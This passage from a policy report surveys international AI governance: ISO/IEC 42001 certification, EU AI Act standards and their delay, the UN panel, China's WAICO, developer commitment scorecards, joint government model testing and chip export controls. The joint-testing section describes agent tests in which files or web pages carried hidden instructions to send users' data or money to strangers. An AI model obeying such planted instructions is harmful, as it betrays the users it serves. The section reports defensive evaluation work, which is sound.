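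A company seeking certification hires a certification body, since ISO doesn't issue certificates itself. The auditors first read the company's documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether it follows its own procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. In 2025, ISO and the IEC published a further standard, ISO/IEC 42006, on what these auditors need to know.

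The standard does not set a test that the model must pass. Suppose one company accepts a 5% difference between the rates at which its software selects men and women, and another accepts 20%. Both can earn the certificate if they measure the difference, keep records and act when their own limit is exceeded. A frontier developer could also hold a certificate that covers its commercial products but not its research models. The certificate is evidence that a company has a process for noticing and handling problems. This is useful because a company without such a process will probably miss more of them, but the certificate gives little information about how any particular model behaves.

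The EU's AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation judge risk against its own objectives. European drafters therefore started work on a separate quality-management standard for the Act.

### Rules on training data

Convention 108, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1981, was the first binding treaty on data protection. It has 55 parties, including several in Africa and Latin America, but the United States and China are not among them. Convention 108+, the version modernised in 2018, needed 38 ratifications to take effect among the countries that had accepted it, and was still a few short in 2025.

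Under Convention 108+, a developer that trains a model on personal data needs a legitimate basis. The data must be accurate, relevant and proportionate to a stated purpose, and the developer must examine the likely effect on people's rights before training begins. People may ask for the reasoning behind a system's decision about them. They may also refuse a purely automated decision that significantly affects them unless someone takes their views into account.

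These duties apply only to information about identifiable people. A chemistry paper that could help someone make a weapon contains no personal data apart from its authors' names, so the convention does not cover whether a model should learn from it. The convention also predates large language models. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that data governance developed around a record with an owner and a location, whereas a generative system also infers, produces, remembers and acts on information. Removing what a trained model learned from a person's record is much harder than deleting that record from a database, and Convention 108+ gives no method for it.

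Other frameworks govern transfers of personal data between countries. The EU allows free transfers to countries whose protection it considers adequate and, since 2023, to American companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's highest court struck down both earlier arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data. Under the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, which grew out of a 2011 scheme among Pacific Rim economies, a private certifier checks a company's privacy practices against a common set of requirements, and a national regulator can act if the company breaks its promises.

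For training data, these frameworks mainly concern whether protection continues when the data moves. They don't cover whether the data is accurate enough to train on, or what a model might learn to do with it. It is also unclear whether a company that trains a model in one country and sends only its parameters abroad is transferring the personal data it was trained on. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and left authorities to decide case by case.

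The ISO/IEC 5259 series addresses data quality. Its first five parts cover, in order, terms, measures, management, the process for preparing and labelling data, and oversight by an organisation's leaders. Many of the measures are simple ratios. If a hospital has 10,000 skin images and 600 lack a diagnosis, the diagnosis field is 94% complete. That data set could still contain almost no images of dark skin. Other measures cover balance between categories and how well the data represents the people on whom the hospital will use the system.

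The series doesn't specify whether 94% is good enough, because that depends on the use. It also doesn't determine whether the hospital had the right to use the images. It suits a labelled collection of this kind better than the trillions of words that go into a frontier model, where nobody can check each document and there is no obvious population for the text to represent. Together, the data rules protect privacy and may make ordinary systems more accurate, but they do little to stop a model from learning something dangerous.

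### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some stand alone, such as software for hiring, education, credit or law enforcement. Others are safety components in products such as toys and medical devices. The Act requires, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy and sufficiently representative training data. It leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the EU cites one of these European standards in its Official Journal, products that follow it are legally presumed to meet the law. The standards blogger adamleonsmith explains that a company that can't use a harmonised standard must show compliance another way, which is more complex and costly.

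The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for these standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data sets, human oversight and cybersecurity. The first deadline, April 2025, slipped to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed that date too.

JTC 21, the joint committee doing the work, was one of the largest and most diverse in European standardisation, and it had to reach consensus with limited staff and money. adamleonsmith adds that the Commission was asking for standards on some subjects where no established practice existed. Such delays are common in the EU even for less novel technology. Makers of connected radio equipment waited until 2025 for harmonised standards on certain cybersecurity duties, and the revision of a European cement standard has taken more than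 ten years.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to postpone the high-risk duties, which were due to start for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, lawmakers adopted the final text on 29 June 2026 and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, 12 months later than planned. JTC 21's first standard received approval only around the summer of 2026, and participants in a Brookings discussion that July counted it among the season's successes. Four and a half years will have passed between the Commission's request and the start of the duties for stand-alone systems.

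The official reason for the delay was the missing standards, and the timing supports this, since the standards bodies had missed their deadline before the Commission proposed any postponement. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission's consultations had also found delays in appointing national authorities and in designating the bodies that would assess products. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and civil society, supported tying the deadlines to the standards.

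When the harmonised standards ran late, the Commission could have tried writing its own "common specifications", as the AI Act allows, instead of proposing a postponement. It proposed the delay without a separate impact assessment, on the ground that the changes were technical, although it estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Business groups had called for a later start during the consultation, while NGOs and members of the public disputed the need for one.

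Industry's influence is clearest in the choice of dates. The Commission wanted stand-alone duties to start six months after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and by December 2027 at the latest. CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, asked for fixed dates instead, and lawmakers agreed. Lawmakers hoped this would make the rules clearer and more predictable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. If the Commission had confirmed the standards on 1 December 2026, its version would have started the duties in June 2027, six months before the fixed date. Manufacturers also got much of what they wanted on machinery, which now follows its own sector's rules rather than most of the Act's high-risk provisions.

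Companies lost on other points. CCIA Europe wanted existing generative AI systems to have a year's grace before they had to start marking their output. The Commission had proposed six months, and the final law allows four. The Commission also wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems they have decided are not high-risk, but lawmakers kept the requirement. They also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

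The missing standards explain the postponement of the August 2026 deadline better than industry pressure does. Industry pressure better explains why the new dates can't be moved earlier if the standards are finished early. The two causes overlap somewhat because companies supply many of the experts who draft the standards, but that falls far short of showing that companies slowed the work on purpose.

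The delay matters more to job applicants and borrowers than to people worried about frontier models. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, began in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, on schedule. Those duties rely on a code of practice that independent experts drafted in about ten months, with comments from companies and civil society. The code was also late, but only by about two months. A small group of appointed drafters seems much faster than a standards committee that needs consensus, although companies can decline to sign a code and the Act gives it less legal weight than a harmonised standard.

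### The UN panel and the Geneva Dialogue

The UN has tried to produce a common account of the evidence rather than rules. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, and its two co-chairs write a summary. Neither body can adopt binding rules, and both are limited to the UN's existing resources and voluntary contributions.

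The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". China supported the panel and asked it to treat help for countries that lack computing power and expertise (capacity-building) as a core issue.

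The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first full report for 2027. According to the UN (2026), the panel's central problem is that governments need evidence for their decisions but may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait until it is conclusive. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said scientists cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Brookings reports that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

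The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 170 countries and 4,200 participants. The United States took part at working level. The meeting produced a plan for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a world regulator.

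The co-chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists. AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity. Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits. Developers and governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout an AI system's life. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Few delegations would probably disagree with any of these points. None of the four areas contains a "red line", although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had named red lines as one of his four priorities in Geneva, according to IISD, a sustainable-development institute.

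The founding resolution limits both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, and officials repeated this before the meeting, as Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports. Guterres renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons in his opening speech, but the Dialogue can't take up that subject. The Council of Europe convention also excludes defence. Neither the only AI treaty nor the only AI forum open to every state therefore covers the uses over which governments compete hardest.

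### China in the standards bodies, and its own organisation

China takes part in most of the technical bodies. The joint ISO and IEC committee that produced ISO/IEC 42001 held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, although an American body runs its secretariat. Each country has one vote on the committee, so China can't pass a standard alone, but a country that sends many experts can influence the drafts. At an ITU summit in July 2026, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating large AI models.

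China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. A Chinese foreign ministry official said then that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that another eight countries joined soon afterwards and that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance.

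Some participants in the Brookings discussion thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments, and noted that no Western country had joined. They thought China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, than through diplomacy. WAICO has hardly begun work, so it is too early to judge the guidelines. But if its members adopted testing or documentation rules that differed from those of ISO or the EU, companies selling in both markets would have to duplicate paperwork, which common standards are meant to prevent.

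### Shared definitions as a result

These bodies may deserve credit for more than the duties they impose. Chatham House accepts that the UN Dialogue can't bind the United States or China but argues that it can help other countries connect their rules. At Geneva, Costa Rica suggested that countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which would mean shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and tests that work in several languages.

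The OECD's definition of an AI system shows that international standard-setting can work. The EU based its own definition on it, and the Council of Europe convention uses it almost word for word. A company that falls under one set of rules can therefore be fairly sure that it falls under the others. The definition spread without enforcement because drafters found it easier to borrow than to write another, much as the coordination game predicts.

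Participants in the Brookings discussion said that Chinese AI law uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk found in international scientific reports on AI safety. If they are right, China adopted these categories without a treaty, and American and Chinese officials who discuss an accident will at least classify it in the same way. However, the remarks are anonymous and second-hand, and a law can use these categories without imposing many obligations.

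Definitions and evidence reports are real outputs, and they take little effort compared with the burden of regulating in several incompatible ways. But they don't make a government more willing to accept a stricter rule. The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will test how far governments agree, because its co-chairs must hold talks among them on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The General Assembly may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

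## Audits and joint tests: whether developers follow international rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have produced most of the documents that international commitments call for from AI developers. Other large developers have produced fewer, and outsiders have rarely checked how any company's written policies work in practice. The most demanding promise, to stop work on a model whose risks the company can't control, has weakened since the companies made it.

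The widest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI. Seven reviewers graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using public evidence and company survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Grades range from F (0) to A+ (4.3).

| Developer | Report under the G7 code | Seoul commitments | Safety framework published | EU code of practice | Overall score |
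|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Signed | Yes | Signed | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Signed | Yes | Signed | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Signed | Yes | Signed | 2.01 |
| Meta | No | Signed | Yes | Declined | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Not eligible | Signed | No | No public position | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not eligible | Not signed | No | No public position | 0.87 |
| xAI | No | Signed | Yes | Safety chapter only | 0.65 |
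| DeepSeek | Not eligible | Not signed | No | No public position | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | Signed | No | Signed | 0.33 |

The three companies that made every commitment ranked highest, but among the rest, companies that made more commitments did not consistently score higher. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code and came last, while Meta refused the EU code and came fourth. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and Alibaba Cloud didn't, yet their scores are almost identical.

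Some of the link among the highest-scoring companies is also automatic, because three of the 37 indicators are the commitments themselves. The institute can't verify what companies tell it, and four of the nine companies didn't answer its survey.

### Reports under the G7 code

By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from organisations on how they follow the G7 code. Of these, 25 came from the first round, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and the other 35 appeared in 2026. At least 15 of the first 25 organisations filed again, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Meta, xAI and Mistral have never filed a report.

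Ten of the 2026 reports came from French organisations, which had filed none in the first round. Japan had the most first-round reports, with nine. Japan launched the process in 2023 and France held the G7 presidency in 2026, so encouragement from those governments probably explains some of the participation. One of the French newcomers is RATP, the Paris transport operator. A Korean preparatory school has filed twice. These organisations' reports may be useful to their customers, but they add little to public knowledge about frontier models.

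*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on 24 first-round reports, a survey of 110 people and interviews with some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with material on particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. A customer usually could not have told from the reports whether one company tested its models more thoroughly than another.

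Many of the 39 questions asked whether an organisation did something, without asking how. Companies described "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but rarely reported how often the testers succeeded. Most didn't separate what they already did from what they planned to do. The OECD publishes the reports without reviewing or verifying them, so its summary of the first 20, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), is only as reliable as the companies' accounts.

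*Unmitigated?* (2026) finds the May 2026 version of the questionnaire better than the first, but the new version still has no questions about which risks a company faces or which safeguard addresses each one. A company could therefore describe its process for managing risk without naming any risks. The paper suggests that companies report against a fixed list of controls, such as the 72 practices in the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency.

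There is modest evidence that reporting changes organisations' behaviour. Bogen and colleagues found that preparing a report gave organisations a reason to clarify who was responsible for what and to look for gaps in their policies. However, these organisations had volunteered, and participants in an earlier University of Tokyo study objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports. This fits the theory of shallow agreements, which predicts that a reporting system is easy to join if it embarrasses nobody.

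### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. The text, reproduced in ETO's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), set the deadline as the next AI summit, which took place in France in February 2025.

Twelve of the twenty companies have published frameworks. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, names the eight that had not done so in early 2025. Of these, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a policy for AI on its devices. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had published nothing. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* still counted eight companies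 without a framework, including all three Chinese signatories. Mistral and Z.ai still had not published one by June 2026. Mistral may have given one privately to the EU's AI Office, since the EU code requires this of signatories with the most capable models.

The timing of the frameworks helps separate the effect of the Seoul commitment from what companies would have done anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the summit, so the commitment can't explain those three. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published theirs, xAI's as a draft, within about a week in February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. Six companies would be unlikely to choose the same week without that deadline. This is the clearest case of an international commitment changing what AI developers did, though the only certain change was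 in what they published.

Twelve AI companies' safety frameworks scored poorly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), which graded them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

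The scores are low partly because aviation is a demanding standard for a young industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Cohere's framework emphasises the risks of particular uses, not only catastrophes, which probably lowered its score. The 54% is more informative because it includes only commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' written commitments but didn't examine whether the companies kept them. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and often left unclear who would decide. An outsider would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a promise.

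Most of the evidence on what developers do in practice comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic and Meta say they have put most of their frameworks into operation, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still working on theirs in mid-2026.

The Seoul signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally as a model approaches a red line. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do, as companies in a restraint dilemma would.

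Anthropic has nevertheless shown some restraint. It judged its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws in nearly every major operating system, too dangerous to release without tight restrictions, and it lost sales as a result, at least for a while. But Anthropic had its own policy on dangerous capabilities before the Seoul summit, and it had other reasons to avoid selling a product that could help criminals break into banks, so the decision is weak evidence of the effect of an international promise.

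### Signing the EU code

Signatories of the EU's code of practice are hardly more transparent than other developers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models on transparency, 18 of them from signatories. The signatories' models averaged 27.6 points and the others 26.3.

| Subject | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
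| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Computing and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

Nearly all of the signatories' advantage came from documents about how to use the models. Non-signatories did better on training data and computing, plausibly because more of their models were open-weight and developers usually describe how a model works when they publish it. Signatories send much of the documentation the code requires to the AI Office or to companies that build on their models, so a low public score isn't a breach. The comparison can't show whether the signatories became more open after signing.

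Evidence from the United States suggests that the first firms to sign a commitment are often those that were already the most careful. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they kept promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The first seven to sign generally scored higher than those that signed two months later. Both groups had had more than 15 months to comply, so the paper explains the gap by suggesting that the first group's practices already fitted the promises better. The six highest scorers, each with at least 66%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. The association may have helped them, or careful companies may have been more likely to join.

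The evidence from *MÖVE* and the Future of Life Institute predates August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The threat of fines could produce better compliance than the signatures did.

### Who holds ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Several large developers hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. Amazon announced one in November 2024 for four cloud services, including Bedrock, which offers models from several developers. Google Cloud, Anthropic and Microsoft followed over the next four months. Anthropic's certificate covers its AI management system, and Microsoft's first covered its 365 Copilot assistants.

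A certificate covers only the activities within its scope. A bank that uses an Anthropic model through Bedrock can rely on Amazon's certificate for how Amazon manages the service, but not for how Anthropic trained the model. Private auditors examined these companies' records, which makes a certificate better evidence of practice than a G7 report. But the detailed findings normally stay between the auditor and the company, so outsiders can't tell whether the company changed anything to pass or simply documented what it already did. Studies of older standards are a better guide to that question because researchers have data from many more companies.

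### Joint tests by government institutes

An international rule based on tests of models will work only if different testers reach similar results.

The international network of government AI institutes has been working on this problem. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that its members agreed in San Diego in December 2025 to concentrate on measurement. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

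In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a single Meta model in the first joint exercise. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and use software tools to complete tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the network's largest so far. Every founding member except the United States took part, although one set of tests used American code.

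One half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of private information. Two unnamed models, a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one, attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport, and a model passed if it refused. Other tasks were harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. A model passed these if it completed the user's task and ignored the instruction.

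The larger model passed 46% of the time on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller model averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

Some of the differences also had little to do with safety. On tasks involving private information, the smaller model's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers concluded that the model was less able to carry out the malicious instructions in Farsi, and they expect it to become less safe in that language as it becomes more capable. A regulator who saw only the pass rate would have concluded that the model was safer in Farsi.

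The graders disagreed as well. People graded each result, and the institutes compared their grades with those of two other AI models. One model's grades differed from the human grades on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23–41%. The models were usually more lenient than the people, though both were stricter in Mandarin. Human testers also disagreed with each other about, for example, whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some marked doubtful cases as a pass or a fail, while others preferred to leave them out.

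The other half of the exercise covered hacking. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 security puzzles from two benchmarks, with ten attempts at each. They began with identical settings and then changed them one at a time. The European Commission describes the AI Office's part in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

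The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Removing one tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could process added almost no successes. But one model did much worse when the testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other barely changed. Seah and colleagues therefore recommend finding good settings for each model before a full test. Using identical settings for every model may understate what one of them can do.

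The number of attempts also affected the results. On the easier benchmark of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 39. If a model solves a puzzle half the time, two institutes that each try it once will disagree half the time, even if their methods are otherwise identical. Five attempts gave a much steadier result, and ten were little better. The tests on fraud and leaks used only one run for each model and language.

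Some failures were the testers' fault. One puzzle referred to the file "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of technical faults appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, although a better model could often have worked around them.

Much more capable agents have appeared since, so the success rates are out of date, but the measurement problems remain. If governments wanted to enforce a limit on hacking ability, they would first have to agree on the puzzles, the settings, the number of attempts and who marks the answers. The exercise moved nine members closer to such an agreement. Because the models were anonymous and the purpose was to improve the tests, the exercise gives no evidence on whether any developer follows international rules.

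### Data-protection orders

Orders from data-protection authorities have led companies to change AI services within weeks. These cases also avoid much of the selection problem, because the companies didn't volunteer and researchers can compare the same service before and after an order.

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and the Garante then listed the changes it wanted.

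ChatGPT became available in Italy again on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published an explanation of how it trained its models on personal data, given Europeans a form for objecting to that use, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. These changes matched the Garante's demands so closely that the order was almost certainly the cause. But OpenAI said it could not yet correct false statements that ChatGPT made about people, and offered to delete the information instead. The Garante fined the company €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

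In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek what data its chatbot collected, where the company stored that data and whether it used the data for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but many users could still access the website. Such orders are less effective against companies that have no local office and little to lose by ignoring them.

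South Korea had more success with DeepSeek. The company suspended new downloads of its app there in February 2025, after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns. The regulator found that the app had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent, including the text users typed, which it sent to a ByteDance affiliate. DeepSeek stopped sending that text, rewrote its privacy policy and resumed downloads at the end of April.

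Italy had been a party to Convention 108 for decades, but the Garante's power to give orders to OpenAI came from the GDPR and Italian law. South Korea isn't a party to the convention and relied on its own privacy law. In both countries the regulator could keep a company's service out of a market the company wanted, which neither the OECD nor the G7 can do.

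## Case histories of supply coalitions, from CoCom to November 2026

Countries have restricted technology together most successfully when they saw the same threat and gave up little trade. The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, which lasted 44 years, met both conditions for much of the Cold War. Controls on AI chips have met them less fully. The United States has usually acted first, its allies have followed months later and only in part, and several measures have lasted less than six months.

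The cases are easier to compare if we ask whether the members aligned, how long that took, what the target did and whether the policy lasted.

| Case | Did members align? | How long did it take? | What did the target do? | Did the policy last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1950 | Mostly, with repeated disputes | Under two years from the first US restrictions | Smuggled, spied and copied | 44 years |
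| US chip controls, October 2022 | Japan and the Netherlands, on some equipment | 9 to 11 months | Stockpiled, built substitutes, restricted minerals | In force, with frequent changes |
| US diffusion rule, January 2025 | No, several partners objected | Never happened | Had little time to respond | Four months |
| US restriction on the H20 chip, April 2025 | Washington acted alone | Not applicable | Discouraged purchases once sales could resume | Three months |
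| China's wider rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Beijing acted alone | Not applicable | The US suspended a rule of its own | Three weeks |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | On principles, not on controls | 25 signatories in eight months | Chinese state media condemned it | Too early to tell |
| US order on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | No, allies lost access too | Not applicable | Foreign governments questioned their reliance on US models | 18 days |

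### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States began restricting exports to the Soviet bloc in 1948. It needed Western Europe to do the same, because a Soviet factory that couldn't buy an American machine could often buy a British or French one. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

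CoCom's members agreed, without a treaty, on lists of arms, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses, and each government enforced the lists under its own law. Any member could veto another's request to make an exception for a sale. A 1951 US law also allowed Washington to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, at a time when Western Europe depended on American money and troops.

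The members still quarrelled over how much to restrict. During the Korean War they applied a stricter embargo to China than to the Soviet Union, but Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 and most of the others followed. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver, and Washington gave up after about five months.

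The Soviet Union bought embargoed technology through front companies, stole designs and copied IBM's computers. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviets milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, and the sale didn't become public until 1987. Soviet computing still fell years behind, though central planning probably contributed to the lag along with the embargo.

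CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The embargo had cost most members little because they traded little with the Soviet bloc. But China is one of the largest buyers of chipmaking equipment, so a government that restricts those sales gives up far more.

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has a broader membership and weaker rules. Each of its 42 states decides its own licences, and none can veto another's sale. But any member, including Russia, can block an addition to the common lists. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and several allies began adopting identical controls outside the arrangement. In September 2024, for example, Washington introduced controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology. It waived its licence requirement for countries that adopted the same controls, which gave other governments an incentive to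 align that Wassenaar's consensus rule does not provide.

### The October 2022 controls

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls the American chip controls of 7 October 2022 unilateral and extraterritorial. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes them as coordinated with the Netherlands and Japan. The dates largely reconcile the two accounts. Washington published its rules before either ally had agreed to match them. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it. Japan's controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment began that July, and the Dutch controls on lithography machines began in September.

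The delay gave Chinese factories time to stockpile equipment. The allies' rules were also narrower than the American ones, and Washington spent much of 2024 pressing Japan and the Netherlands to restrict the servicing of machines already in China. In December 2024 it extended its controls to more foreign-made equipment but exempted both countries, which had their own controls. An ally could therefore keep control of its own export licensing if its restrictions were strict enough. The 1951 threat to cut off aid worked the same way, but the penalty was harsher.

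American companies looked for ways to keep selling within the rules. Nvidia designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, with data links slow enough to fall below the American limit. The Commerce Department changed the limit a year later to cover both, and Nvidia responded with the weaker H20.

China complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory from the American company Micron, and that summer it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than many American officials had expected. In 2024 China set up a new chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), but it had launched its first such fund in 2014, so the controls can explain only part of the spending.

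The core of the October 2022 controls has remained in force for four years, through a change of president. It is the most durable restriction on AI chips so far and the one allies have matched most closely.

### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend chip licensing to almost the whole world. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion sorted countries into three tiers (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Eighteen close allies had preferential access to chips. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, had almost no access. Every other country faced a cap on the computing power it could import, which it could exceed only under certain conditions. The rule also introduced the first export controls on the parameters of the most advanced closed models, covering those trained with more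 than 10^26 computing operations.

Washington hadn't negotiated the tiers with the countries in them. The rule put ten EU members in the top tier and the other 17 in the middle one, although all 27 share a single market. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates objected to the idea that they had to stay at least a generation behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. It argued that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. Because companies never had to comply, the rule does not show whether worldwide caps would have reduced China's access to chips. The episode suggests, however, that a country is less willing to cooperate with a control system that ranks it below its neighbours.

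### Two chips and several reversals

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the government said it would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal that restored supplies of Chinese rare-earth magnets. Nvidia then agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

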